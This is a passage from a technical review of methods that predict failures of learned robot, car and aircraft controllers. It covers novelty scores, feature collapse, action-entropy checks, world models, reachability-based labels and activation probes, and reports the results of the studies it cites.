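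An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the crash. That would usually have left time to stop, since a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, the highest speed in these tests, stops in about 2.7 seconds if it brakes at 5 m/s². However, the darkness and weather came on gradually, and the scene often looked unusual well before anything went wrong. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made early prediction easier. A load falling off a lorry would give no such warning. The researchers also computed the alarms from recordings, so no person or fallback controller ever took over.

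The type of autoencoder mattered a lot. A simple one with a single hidden layer predicted 72% of the crashes and exits at the 5% setting, almost as many as the variational autoencoder. A convolutional autoencoder, a type designed for images, predicted only 19 of 526, or about 4%. Its AUROC was still 0.86, so it ranked dangerous stretches above normal ones fairly well, but few of its scores reached the threshold.

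For comparison, Stocco and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method, DeepRoad, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. It predicted 33%, with false alarms in 9.7% of stretches in changed conditions.

### Where a walking robot can step

A legged robot can easily collect examples of safe ground by walking on it, but collecting examples of unsafe ground means letting it fall. Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter therefore trained their anomaly detector only on safe ground and treated everything unfamiliar as unsafe (*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, 2020).

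Researchers steered ANYmal, a four-legged robot, through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. Software located each foothold in the robot's camera images and cut out the patch around it, producing 10,000 training patches without labelling by hand. The researchers ran the tests at a search-and-rescue training site, where they marked unsafe patches by hand.

They compared the autoencoder with a normalising flow, a model that estimates how likely a code is among safe patches. The flow took its codes from the encoder half of an autoencoder but did not use the redrawn image. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

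| Input | Reconstruction error | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Depth | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Colour and depth | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Colour, depth and surface direction | 0.945 | 0.951 |

With colour images alone, reconstruction error was worse than guessing because the autoencoder usually redrew unsafe patches better than safe ones. Wellhausen and colleagues point out that concrete walls and asphalt have very similar textures. A smooth wall, like the white one in the four-pixel example, is probably also easier to redraw than grass.

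Adding colour to depth improved the flow but made reconstruction error worse. Colour helps to tell tall grass, which the robot can push through, from a solid obstacle. But it also varies a lot across safe ground, and all of that variation adds to the squared pixel error used to measure novelty. Once the input included the direction in which each surface faces, the two methods performed almost equally well. The autoencoder took 9 milliseconds per image on a small onboard computer, compared with 43 for the flow.

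Even a detector with a fairly high AUROC can reject so many safe patches that a robot has little room to move. With colour and depth, the flow had to reject 57% of safe patches to reject 95% of unsafe ones. Training on patches from more outings, especially in rain and twilight, improved this trade-off considerably.

### When an unfamiliar image is easy to redraw

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, examined why an autoencoder can miss something new. They first repeated a test from Richter and Roy's paper. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits recognised 100 other digits as familiar and flagged 100 letters in unusual fonts as novel.

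They then removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training images. The new autoencoder failed to flag 83 of 100 images of these digits as unfamiliar, presumably because it could redraw them using strokes learned from the other digits. Roads pose the same difficulty, since a zebra crossing where pedestrians are about to step out can look much like one where the car may drive on.

Their first fix was to shrink the code from 50 numbers to seven, one for each remaining digit, and to resize the other layers. This reduced the misses from 83 to 8, with false alarms on 8 of 100 familiar digits.

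The second repair, called semantic novelty detection, compares the labels a classifier gives to the original image and the autoencoder's copy, rather than their pixels. The image counts as novel if the labels differ. For example, if the autoencoder turns a 3 into something like an 8, the labels differ even when few pixels do. This method missed none of the unseen digits or letters, but it wrongly flagged 20 of 100 familiar digits as novel.

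Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms less critical than misses, but that depends on what the gate does next. A false alarm on one in five familiar images would be tolerable in a robot that only slows down, but not in a car that stops. Rausch and colleagues also found the best layer sizes by experimenting on this same task, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Because a driving network outputs a steering angle instead of a label, engineers would have to decide how large a difference in angle counts as novel.

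### Ignoring the clouds

Pixel error also rises when something irrelevant to the task changes, such as the shape of the clouds or the colour of a shop sign. Chen and colleagues removed such details before the autoencoder received the image. Their method traces which pixels contributed most to the steering network's output and produces a saliency mask, an image in which mainly those pixels stand out. On a road, these are often the edges of the lane. The autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the masks instead of the photographs.

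They also replaced squared error with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The index is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. In one example, they brightened one copy of a road photograph and added random noise to another. The squared errors were almost the same, at 90.6 and 91.7, but the similarity to the original was 0.98 for the brighter copy and 0.64 for the noisy one. The noisy copy's lower score fits earlier findings that noise disturbs image networks more than changes in brightness do.

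The main test used photographs of California roads as familiar images and pictures from an indoor track for model cars as novel ones. Squared error on the original photographs separated the two sets worst. Using masks instead improved the separation, and combining masks with structural similarity gave the best result. The average similarity between a mask and its copy was about 0.7 for the roads and almost 0 for the track, and the method flagged all 500 track images.

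However, this was an easy test, because an indoor track is very different from a public road. The masks may also omit an unfamiliar obstacle if the steering network has learned to ignore that part of the image, in which case the autoencoder cannot flag the obstacle. Methods that search for road obstacles by redrawing the scene from a map of labelled objects do not depend on the steering network in this way.

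### Keeping the encoder and dropping the copy

In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) compared reconstruction error with newer scores on a robot that follows paths indoors and outdoors. They used 180 ten-second recordings. In half of them, something went wrong after eight seconds: the camera images turned black, the path was blocked, or a moving obstacle suddenly appeared close by. Half of all the recordings came from offices and gardens unlike the training data, so a useful score had to stay low while the robot drove normally in a new place.

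Reconstruction error was unreliable for detecting blocked paths when the obstruction had few visible features. Fine texture unrelated to the robot's path also raised the error, which caused false alarms.

One comparison isolates the effect of the score, because Wang and colleagues used the same trained variational autoencoder twice. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*, and training pulls these towards 0 and 1. Instead of redrawing the image, the program can measure how far they are from those values, using a quantity called the KL divergence:

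> *s(x)* = ½ · Σ (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²)

A number with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to the score, while one with mean 3 and spread 1 adds 4.5. This score detected failures better than the same network's pixel error, and better than a normalising flow like the one Wellhausen and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues suggest that the code contains less irrelevant detail than the redrawn image. Training requires the decoder, but the robot does not need it afterwards.

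Computing the KL score inside the driving policy gave the best results, but it required retraining the policy with two small extra layers. Wang and colleagues then tested this method on a four-legged Spot robot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure. The method detected every black camera image, every blocked path, and 18 of 20 obstacles that suddenly appeared close by.

After an alarm, the robot identified the part of the image that had raised the score, then turned away from that area or retraced its path. If several attempts failed, it asked a person for help. It recovered from 17 of the 18 sudden obstacles it detected, compared with 11 of 18 when it chose its recovery moves at random.

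## Can a policy's own features reveal novelty, and does novelty mean failure?

Wang and colleagues got their best results by computing the novelty score inside the driving policy. Several other methods also start from the embedding of each camera image that the policy already computes to generate its actions. Such a score takes little extra computation but, like Chen and colleagues' saliency masks, it may miss an obstacle that the policy has learned to ignore.

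### Distance from the training data

The simplest score is the distance from the current embedding to the centre of the nearest cluster of training embeddings. A method called PCA-kmeans computes this distance using 64 clusters, after keeping only the directions in which the training embeddings vary most.

Mahalanobis distance also takes the shape of the data into account. Write *z* for the current embedding, *μ* for the mean of the training embeddings and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction:

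> *s(x)* = √[ (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*) ]

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers that vary independently and average 0 in training, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An embedding of (10, 0) is 10 units from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1 because the first number often varies that much. An embedding of (0, 5) is 5 units from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is also 5, which would be very rare in training.

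PCA-kmeans would miss the second embedding if it kept only the direction with the larger spread, because it would discard the 5 and keep the 0, the most ordinary value possible.

A different weakness of Mahalanobis distance is that it treats the training data as one bell-shaped cloud. A robot that reaches, grasps and places may produce several clouds, with the mean in the empty space between them. An embedding at that mean has a distance of 0, although nothing in training looked like it. Fitting a separate cloud to each group of embeddings reduces the problem. *probly* (2026) describes one such method, DDU, which fits one bell-shaped distribution per class and scores an input by how improbable its embedding is under all of them together.

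### Density and random networks

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, replaced the bell-shaped clouds with a learned model of density. Their system, FAIL-Detect, includes a score called logpZO, based on the flow matching that many policies use to generate motions. A network *v* learns to turn embeddings into random noise:

1. Take the embedding *o* of a training observation and a random vector *n* of the same length, whose entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
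2. Mix the two in a random proportion, and train the network to predict the direction from one to the other, *n* − *o*.
3. In service, move a new embedding one full step in the predicted direction, which gives *o* + *v(o)*.
4. Use the squared length of the result as the score.

> *s(x)* = ‖*o* + *v(o)*‖²

Very long noise vectors are improbable, so a high score marks an unlikely observation. One step is enough because training pairs embeddings with noise at random, so an embedding alone does not determine its noise vector. The network's best prediction is therefore the average noise vector, which is zero, and familiar embeddings should score close to 0. The network has not been trained on unfamiliar embeddings, and its errors on them push the score up.

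Random network distillation, the score with two small networks that Römer and colleagues use, works on a similar principle. If *g* is the network with fixed random weights and *f* the one trained to copy it, the score is

> *s(x)* = ‖*f(z)* − *g(z)*‖

Römer and colleagues gave *f* six layers and *g* only four, so that a mismatch on familiar inputs would not occur just because *f* was too small. In FAIL-Detect's version, the two networks also receive the policy's planned actions.

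With either score, the error can be small on an unfamiliar embedding, because a network sometimes predicts well outside its training data. A more basic limitation, which the distance scores share, is that both scores can only detect differences that the embedding preserves.

### When unfamiliar inputs land on familiar ones

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give an example with two input numbers. Both usually lie within a few units of 0, and the correct label depends almost entirely on whether the first number is positive. A classifier can therefore reach the best possible accuracy while ignoring the second number.

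The input (1, 1000) is extremely unlike the training data, but if the network's embedding keeps only the first number, both it and the ordinary input (1, 0) become 1. This is called feature collapse, and it means that any score computed from the embedding must be the same for both inputs, whether it uses distance, density or random networks.

Training can cause feature collapse even when both input coordinates matter. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained a network to separate two round clusters of points on a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, placing a point that had been far from both clusters on top of one of them.

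Collapse is not always harmful. In the 2020 paper's example, a very abnormal second number matters if it is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. For a robot arm, the ignored feature might be the colour of a tablecloth or the water on a glass that is about to slip. The training data do not show which of these should trigger an alarm.

### Networks that preserve distances

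Distance-aware networks limit collapse by making the embedding change whenever the input does. One of them, DUQ, comes from the 2020 paper. It gives each class a centre in the embedding space, and an input's score is its distance from the nearest centre. Write *K* for the network's total closeness to all the centres and ‖∇*K*‖ for how fast *K* changes as the input changes. Training then adds the penalty

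> *λ* · (‖∇*K*‖² − 1)²

The weight *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty rises if the output changes too fast, which would make distances unreliable, or too slowly, which would allow collapse. Penalizing only fast changes would not prevent collapse, because a network that gives every input the same embedding would incur no penalty. In tests on two-dimensional data, the two-sided penalty gave much better results than the one-sided one. Its inventors call their explanation speculative because the penalty does not control the directions in which the output stays constant, so collapse remains mathematically possible.

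SNGP, another design, builds the limit into each layer. A layer adds a correction *g(x)* to its input *x*, and spectral normalisation caps how far *g* can stretch distances. With a cap of 0.5, two inputs that are 1 unit apart stay between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart after the layer, so they cannot merge. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such layers the minimum distance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001 units.

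SNGP's last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The 2021 paper shows that this approximation becomes overconfident as the training set grows. After training on 1,000 points, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between two groups of training points, but after a million it was about as certain there as inside the groups. DUE, the network the paper proposes, uses a different approximation that stays uncertain in the gap, and it runs only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

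The same paper tested whether such constraints help to distinguish photographs of animals and vehicles, which the networks had trained on, from pictures of house numbers. Two older methods had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.88 without the constraint, and both reached 0.96 with it. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different types of network, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

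These results come from toy data and image classification, and some of the methods are hard to transfer to a robot. DUQ needs classes, but a policy outputs motions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that both DUQ and DDU require changes to the model, which is a serious drawback if the model is a large policy that someone else has trained. DUQ can also be difficult to train. According to *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), it failed to reach reasonable quality on two larger image collections until the researchers replaced its penalty with spectral normalisation.

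FAIL-Detect and Römer and colleagues' system both take the policy's image encoder as ordinary training left it. Feature collapse therefore remains possible in both.

### Nine scores on the same robots

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including logpZO, random network distillation and PCA-kmeans, on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In one real task, a two-armed robot folded a towel. In the other, it stood a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The scores used only successful demonstrations, and the researchers set the thresholds with successful rollouts.

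They then changed the conditions. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through a rollout. On the real robot, the towel to be folded started out crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, and the cloth for the spill was green instead of white or grey.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that finish without an alarm. An uninformative gate gets 50%. The best score in each case averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. On the two accuracy measures in simulation, logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons, random network distillation in 10 and PCA-kmeans in 3. logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per step to compute. STAC, which compares 256 sampled motions with those from the previous step, took 1.45 seconds, too long for the real robot.

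The changed conditions made failure more likely but far from certain. The success rate fell from 96% to 58% for folding the towel and from 82% to 52% for one of the two policies that wiped up the spill.

With thresholds set on familiar rollouts, most of the scores raised alarms in most of the successful rollouts in new conditions, and in some cases in nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because the robot was often slow or jerky even when it finished the task. Resetting the thresholds using successful rollouts from the new conditions helped, but a robot has no such rollouts when it first encounters a scene.

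The learned scores sometimes depended on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

### Watching the actions as well

FIPER, the system by Römer and colleagues, tries to separate harmless novelty from real trouble by checking the policy's actions too. The policies they tested plan 8 or 16 actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. At each planning step, FIPER does the following:

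1. It computes the random-network novelty score from the policy's embedding of the latest observations.
2. It has the policy generate between 30 and 256 alternative plans for the same observations, and measures how widely they scatter.
3. It adds up each quantity over a window of recent planning steps.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

To measure the scatter, FIPER divides the space around the robot's hand into small cells. If *p* is the share of plans that put the hand in a given cell at a given moment, the entropy is

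> *E* = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*

The score adds the entropies for all moments in the plan. Entropy works better here than variance because a robot often has several good options. If 16 of 32 plans pass to the left of an obstacle and 16 to the right, with each group in one cell, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit, because the policy has two clear options. If all 32 plans end up in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits, which suggests that the policy has no clear option.

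Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, robots pushed blocks into matching boxes, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the real tasks, one robot formed a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair under a table. The researchers varied conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair to provoke failures. The last three columns give balanced accuracies.

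| Task | Calibration rollouts | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 50 | 89% | 57% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 50 | 60% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| T-shape | 50 | 40% | 29% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 10 | – | 50% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 10 | – | 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

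PCA-kmeans caught 99% of failures but let only 24% of successful rollouts finish without an alarm, for an average of 0.61. The logpZO score let 84% of successful rollouts finish without an alarm but caught only 55% of failures.

Much of FIPER's advantage over the novelty score comes from the entropy. In the simulated tasks, adding the novelty score to the entropy made almost no difference. It helped in the two real tasks, especially with the chair, but each had only 20 test rollouts. The rise from 0.80 to 0.96 amounts to about four fewer false alarms.

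The figures are also somewhat optimistic for every method, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the test rollouts. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 planning steps long. No rollout in the chair task lasted more than 22 steps, so the windows there covered the whole rollout so far.

### Both signals or either one

The type of threshold affects how much requiring both signals reduces false alarms and delays detection. A constant threshold stays the same throughout a rollout, while a band follows the typical course of the score. The per-step threshold, which Römer and colleagues used for their main results, treats each moment separately and is more sensitive. The conformal guarantee on false alarms covers the constant threshold and the band, but not the per-step threshold.

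| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | per-step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both | band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both | constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either | per-step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either | band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either | constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

At a detection rate of just over 90%, requiring both signals interrupts 35% of successful runs, compared with 57% when either signal is enough. Requiring only one signal raises the alarm earlier, after a fifth of the allotted time instead of nearly a third. Römer and colleagues suggest this option for robots whose failures could injure people or damage expensive items. In a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel does little harm and a person must check every alarm, requiring both makes more sense.

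### How often novelty and failure coincide

FIPER's test data show how well a gate would predict failure if it recognised every altered scene and never fired in a familiar one. In the sorting task, the policy failed in 11 of 100 familiar rollouts and in about 129 of 300 altered ones. By firing in every altered rollout, the gate would catch 129 of the 140 failures (92%), but it would also interrupt 171 of the 260 successes (66%), giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.63.

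The same calculation gives 0.59 for stacking and 0.56 for the T-shape, and the average over the three simulated tasks is about 0.60. The actual novelty score averaged 0.61, and the two signals together averaged 0.70. A better detector of altered scenes would therefore hardly have improved the gate, mainly because novelty and failure often occurred separately.

Novelty and failure did not always occur together. The stacking policy succeeded in 36% of altered scenes because it could cope with some new block sizes and positions. It also failed in 40% of familiar scenes, often because it could not grasp a block.

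A familiar scene can lead to an unfamiliar state, for example after a block has slipped. This probably explains why the novelty score was higher, on average, for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in altered ones. But the slip may already have ruined the attempt by the time the score rises. The pretzel task shows a similar delay. Twisting the rope about its own axis changed how it bent but not how it looked, so the first image contained no sign of the change. The rope began to spring back only after the robot had laid part of it on the table.

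### Policies trained on many tasks

Novelty is a weaker warning of failure when a policy can cope with more new situations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue that unfamiliar observations alone do not reliably predict failure in modern generalist policies, which handle many tasks.

Their alternative checks whether the policy's training determines what to do in the situation. They fine-tune two copies of a pretrained policy on the same data in different orders. Each copy generates a motion by starting from random noise and moving it in small steps towards a finished plan. The score measures how much the copies differ in the direction of each step. Differences near the end count most, because the weight at a fraction *s* of the way is *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 0.11 at one tenth and 9 at nine tenths.

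The researchers tested the disagreement score on the T-shape task, on simulated household tasks with changed layouts and camera angles, and on a real arm with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. The gain came from fewer false alarms: 81% of successful rollouts were allowed to finish, compared with 58% under logpZO and 54% under random network distillation. These averages imply that the disagreement score caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%, so logpZO may still be preferable where a missed failure would have serious consequences.

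Two copies make a small ensemble, so this is not a single-model score. A version that uses less computation adds random noise to the weights of one policy and compares the noisy copy with the original. On the real tasks, this version reached 68%, while two trained copies reached 70% with the same reduced amount of computation and 73% with more. The single-model version made the policy 17% slower.

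### Predicting the next image

A world model predicts what a robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next, given recent observations and actions. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained one on successful runs only in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the compressed next image. The novelty score is the average of these standard deviations, which tends to rise when the recent observations and actions are unlike the training data.

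The test robot had two arms and plugged in cables in a data centre. The researchers set the threshold using seven normal runs, then tested it on seven more normal runs and nine failures, mostly dropped cables. They averaged the results over 32 ways of splitting the normal runs.

| Score | Failures caught | Normal runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95% | 88% |
| logpZO | 91% | 87% |
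| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 46% | 81% |
| PCA-kmeans | 34% | 67% |

With nine failures, each one accounts for 11 percentage points, so the difference between the world model and logpZO is too small to mean much. The difference between the world model and reconstruction error is much larger. The world model also had about 570,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the competing learned methods, because a pretrained network from NVIDIA compressed the images.

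In one recorded failure, the score rose sharply before the cable fell, while the grippers still appeared to hold it. The score also rose when the operator harmlessly abandoned an attempt to grasp a cable, because abandoned attempts made up only a small part of the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that other harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may also cause false alarms.

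A technician, not a learned policy, steered the robot in this test from more than 7,000 miles away. The results show that the score can pick out unusual and failing runs, but they don't show how well it would predict a learned policy's mistakes, which may look different from a person's.

### Familiar objects in the wrong places

Some failures contain nothing that looks new. A robot setting a table may put a familiar cup in the wrong place with an ordinary movement. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) looks for such mistakes by tracking objects instead of scoring whole images.

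A vision-language model finds the objects relevant to the task, and a tracker follows their positions. The better of the two scores tested needs no training. It measures how far each object strays from the nearest path in the demonstrations, then adds a term for how differently the objects move relative to each other. A new tablecloth does not affect the score as long as the tracker still finds the objects.

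Rolland and colleagues tested the score on four tasks from BotFails, a public collection of robot failures, and on two new tasks, setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt. They compared alarms with failures at each moment of a run using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two coincide exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. With calibrated thresholds, their score reached 0.68 on BotFails and 0.64 on the new tasks. The best competing method reached 0.22 on BotFails, and the best on the new tasks, logpZO, reached 0.33.

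In a separate experiment, their other, learned score detected more failures when the network had information about the distances and directions between objects than when it followed each object on its own. In table setting, detection rose from 55% to 84% of faulty moments, with slightly fewer false alarms. In waste sorting, where most failures involve a single object, detection rose from 59% to 82%, but false alarms rose from 7% to 20% of normal moments.

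The choice of tasks favours the method. Rolland and colleagues used only four of the ten BotFails tasks, those with rigid objects that a tracker can easily tell apart. The method doesn't suit towels, ropes or liquids, and its score is wrong if the tracker confuses two cups. It also records only the centre of each object, so it may miss a cup lying on its side in the right place.

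## Can a model learn to predict its own failures?

Engineers build a failure predictor by running the policy many times, labeling the results and training a second model to estimate the risk of failure. The second model can be a full network that takes the camera images as input, or a probe, which is a very small network that takes the policy's internal activations instead.

The predictor can only be as good as its labels, and researchers have used several kinds.

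| What counts as a failure | What the label requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A large steering or speed error | Recordings of human driving | A safe manoeuvre counts as a failure if the human did something else |
| An unfinished task | Someone to judge every rollout | The label does not show when things went wrong |
| A state that leads to an accident | A simulator and the machine's equations of motion | Errors in the simulator become errors in the labels |

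### Disagreement with a human driver

In an early example, *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) trained a model to predict the failures of a small drone's vision system directly from its sensor data, and tested the model on outdoor flights.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool did something similar for cars. Their driving network takes video from a front-facing camera, along with the car's recent speed and steering, and outputs a steering-wheel angle and a speed four times a second. A moment counts as a failure if either output differs from the human driver's by more than a set amount. The failure predictor has almost the same design as the driving network. It estimates whether a failure will occur now or at any of the next eight steps, which cover two seconds.

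The researchers divided about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. The predictor needed separate training data because a network makes smaller errors on its own training data than on new roads, so the first part would have contained too few failures to learn from.

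Hecker and colleagues found that a network can learn to predict these disagreements. However, a correct alarm may come less than two seconds before the error, or only after it has begun. The labels come from recordings in which a human drove throughout, so they can't show whether one of the driving network's errors would have caused a crash or whether the network would have corrected it a moment later.

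### Working backwards from an accident

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, based their labels on what eventually happens to the whole machine. They studied TaxiNet, which does the same job as the network in Sinha and colleagues' taxiing test. TaxiNet estimates a simulated aircraft's position and heading from a camera on its wing, and a simple formula turns those estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it leaves the runway.

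Write *l(s)* for the distance between the aircraft in state *s* and the edge of the runway, with a negative value once the aircraft is outside. Write *s′* for the state that follows when TaxiNet steers. The smallest distance that the aircraft will reach is then

> *V(s)* = min( *l(s)*, *V(s′)* )

The calculation starts at the end of an eight-second period and works backwards. If an aircraft is 3 m inside the edge but TaxiNet will steer it 0.5 m past the edge a few seconds later, *V(s)* is −0.5 m or lower. The camera image from that state is labelled "unsafe", although the aircraft is still on the runway. The unsafe states together form the backward reachable tube. The recoverable region in the Simplex design comes from similar reasoning about the fallback controller rather than the learned one.

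Because no equation describes how TaxiNet responds to a view, Gupta and colleagues used a flight simulator to render the view from about a million states and recorded TaxiNet's steering command for each. They repeated this for three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They could then label 240,000 training images without judging any by hand.

In a follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a neural network to approximate *V*. This took about 15 hours, mostly for rendering images. They estimated that simulating a million complete runs one after another would take about 70 days.

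### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

Gupta and colleagues compared the reachability labels with a simpler method that labels an image unsafe whenever TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than some threshold. The simpler method flagged large errors in some states from which the aircraft still stayed on the runway, and it missed series of errors below the threshold that took the aircraft off the runway from other states. Other thresholds produced similar mistakes.

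The aircraft's position explains part of this. An aircraft near the middle of a 20 m wide runway can briefly steer the wrong way and correct itself when the next images give better estimates. An aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards has no room for even a small error, and may leave the runway even if every estimate is perfect.

An ensemble of five separately trained copies of TaxiNet was also unreliable, because the copies agreed on wrong estimates in some unsafe states and disagreed in some safe ones.

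The researchers trained an image classifier on the reachability labels and tested it in the evening, a time of day absent from the training data. Two of the test airports were new as well. Chakraborty and colleagues report these results for clear skies at the new airports, Newark and San Francisco:

| Airport | Threshold | Unsafe images caught | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
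| Newark | ordinary | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Newark | calibrated | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | ordinary | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| San Francisco | calibrated | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The ordinary threshold flags an image if its predicted risk is at least 50%, while the calibrated one flags it at about 2%. The calibrated threshold should catch 99.5% of unsafe images if new images resemble the calibration images. But the calibration images came from other airports, and at Newark the threshold caught less than 99.5% of unsafe images. At San Francisco it caught nearly all of them, but more than a quarter of all images were false alarms.

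The fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image. On one runway, an aircraft using TaxiNet alone would eventually veer off from 25.75% of starting states. The classifier and fallback together reduced this to 18.24% in the first study and 14.83% in the second.

Stronger braking might help further. Even if the system flagged every image at the 25 images a second it can process, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried switching to noisy GPS estimates whenever the classifier raised an alarm, which greatly reduced the number of unsafe states.

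### Probing a robot policy

Researchers have no convenient equations of motion for a whole scene in which a robot arm handles cloth, lids or markers, so they usually label complete rollouts as successes or failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to train one detector for many tasks, because a general-purpose policy may receive a new instruction and nobody can collect failures for every possible instruction in advance.

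SAFE reads the activations in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. Write *e* for these activations at one step, *g* for a small network with two layers, and *σ* for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score after *t* steps is

> *s(t)* = *σ(g(e₁))* + *σ(g(e₂))* + … + *σ(g(eₜ))*

The score is the sum of the network's outputs so far, so ten steps at 0.1 give a score of 1, while five steps at 0.1 followed by five at 0.9 give a score of 5. Training raises the scores throughout failed rollouts and lowers them throughout successful ones, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure. Because the score never falls, the threshold also changes during a rollout, following the scores of successful runs.

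The probe trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each policy call. A second version replaces the sum with a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

Gu and colleagues had reason to expect that one probe could work for many tasks. They plotted the activations of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, during simulated household tasks, and failed rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region of the plot. In many of these failures, the arm had become unstable and moved out of the camera's view, whatever the task.

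They then recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on a real arm for each of 13 tasks, 780 rollouts in all, and tested the probe on three tasks withheld from its training. They repeated this with five different choices of tasks. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, known tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Distance to recorded successes and failures | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
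| logpZO | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Random network distillation | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

All four scores used the same policy activations and learned from both successes and failures. SAFE did best in every column, but on new tasks with the real arm, its lead over the distance score was smaller than how much the results varied with the choice of tasks. An AUROC of 0.64 means a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one only about two times in three.

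The plot for the real arm showed no clear region of failure. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so the failures had less in common.

False alarms increased too. The researchers set the thresholds on known tasks, and in three of five test settings the probe interrupted successful rollouts of new tasks more often than the chosen limit allowed.

In one simulated test, SAFE had predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures by the end of the first step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the probe probably detects something about the scene or the instruction that makes the task hard for this policy.

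### Training on altered scenes

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the probe for changed conditions. They altered familiar tasks slightly without changing the goal, for example by placing a soft toy near the target or replacing "pick up the cube" with "grab the cube". NLP researchers call such variations contrast sets. The policy then attempted the altered tasks, and the researchers labelled each new rollout as a success or a failure and added it to the data for training the probe and setting its threshold.

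The tests involved larger changes, including new objects, different lighting and, on the real arm, new tasks. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table lists F1 averaged over a range of thresholds, and the F1 of an alarm that is always on.

| Policy | Alarm always on | SAFE | SAFECAST |
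|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
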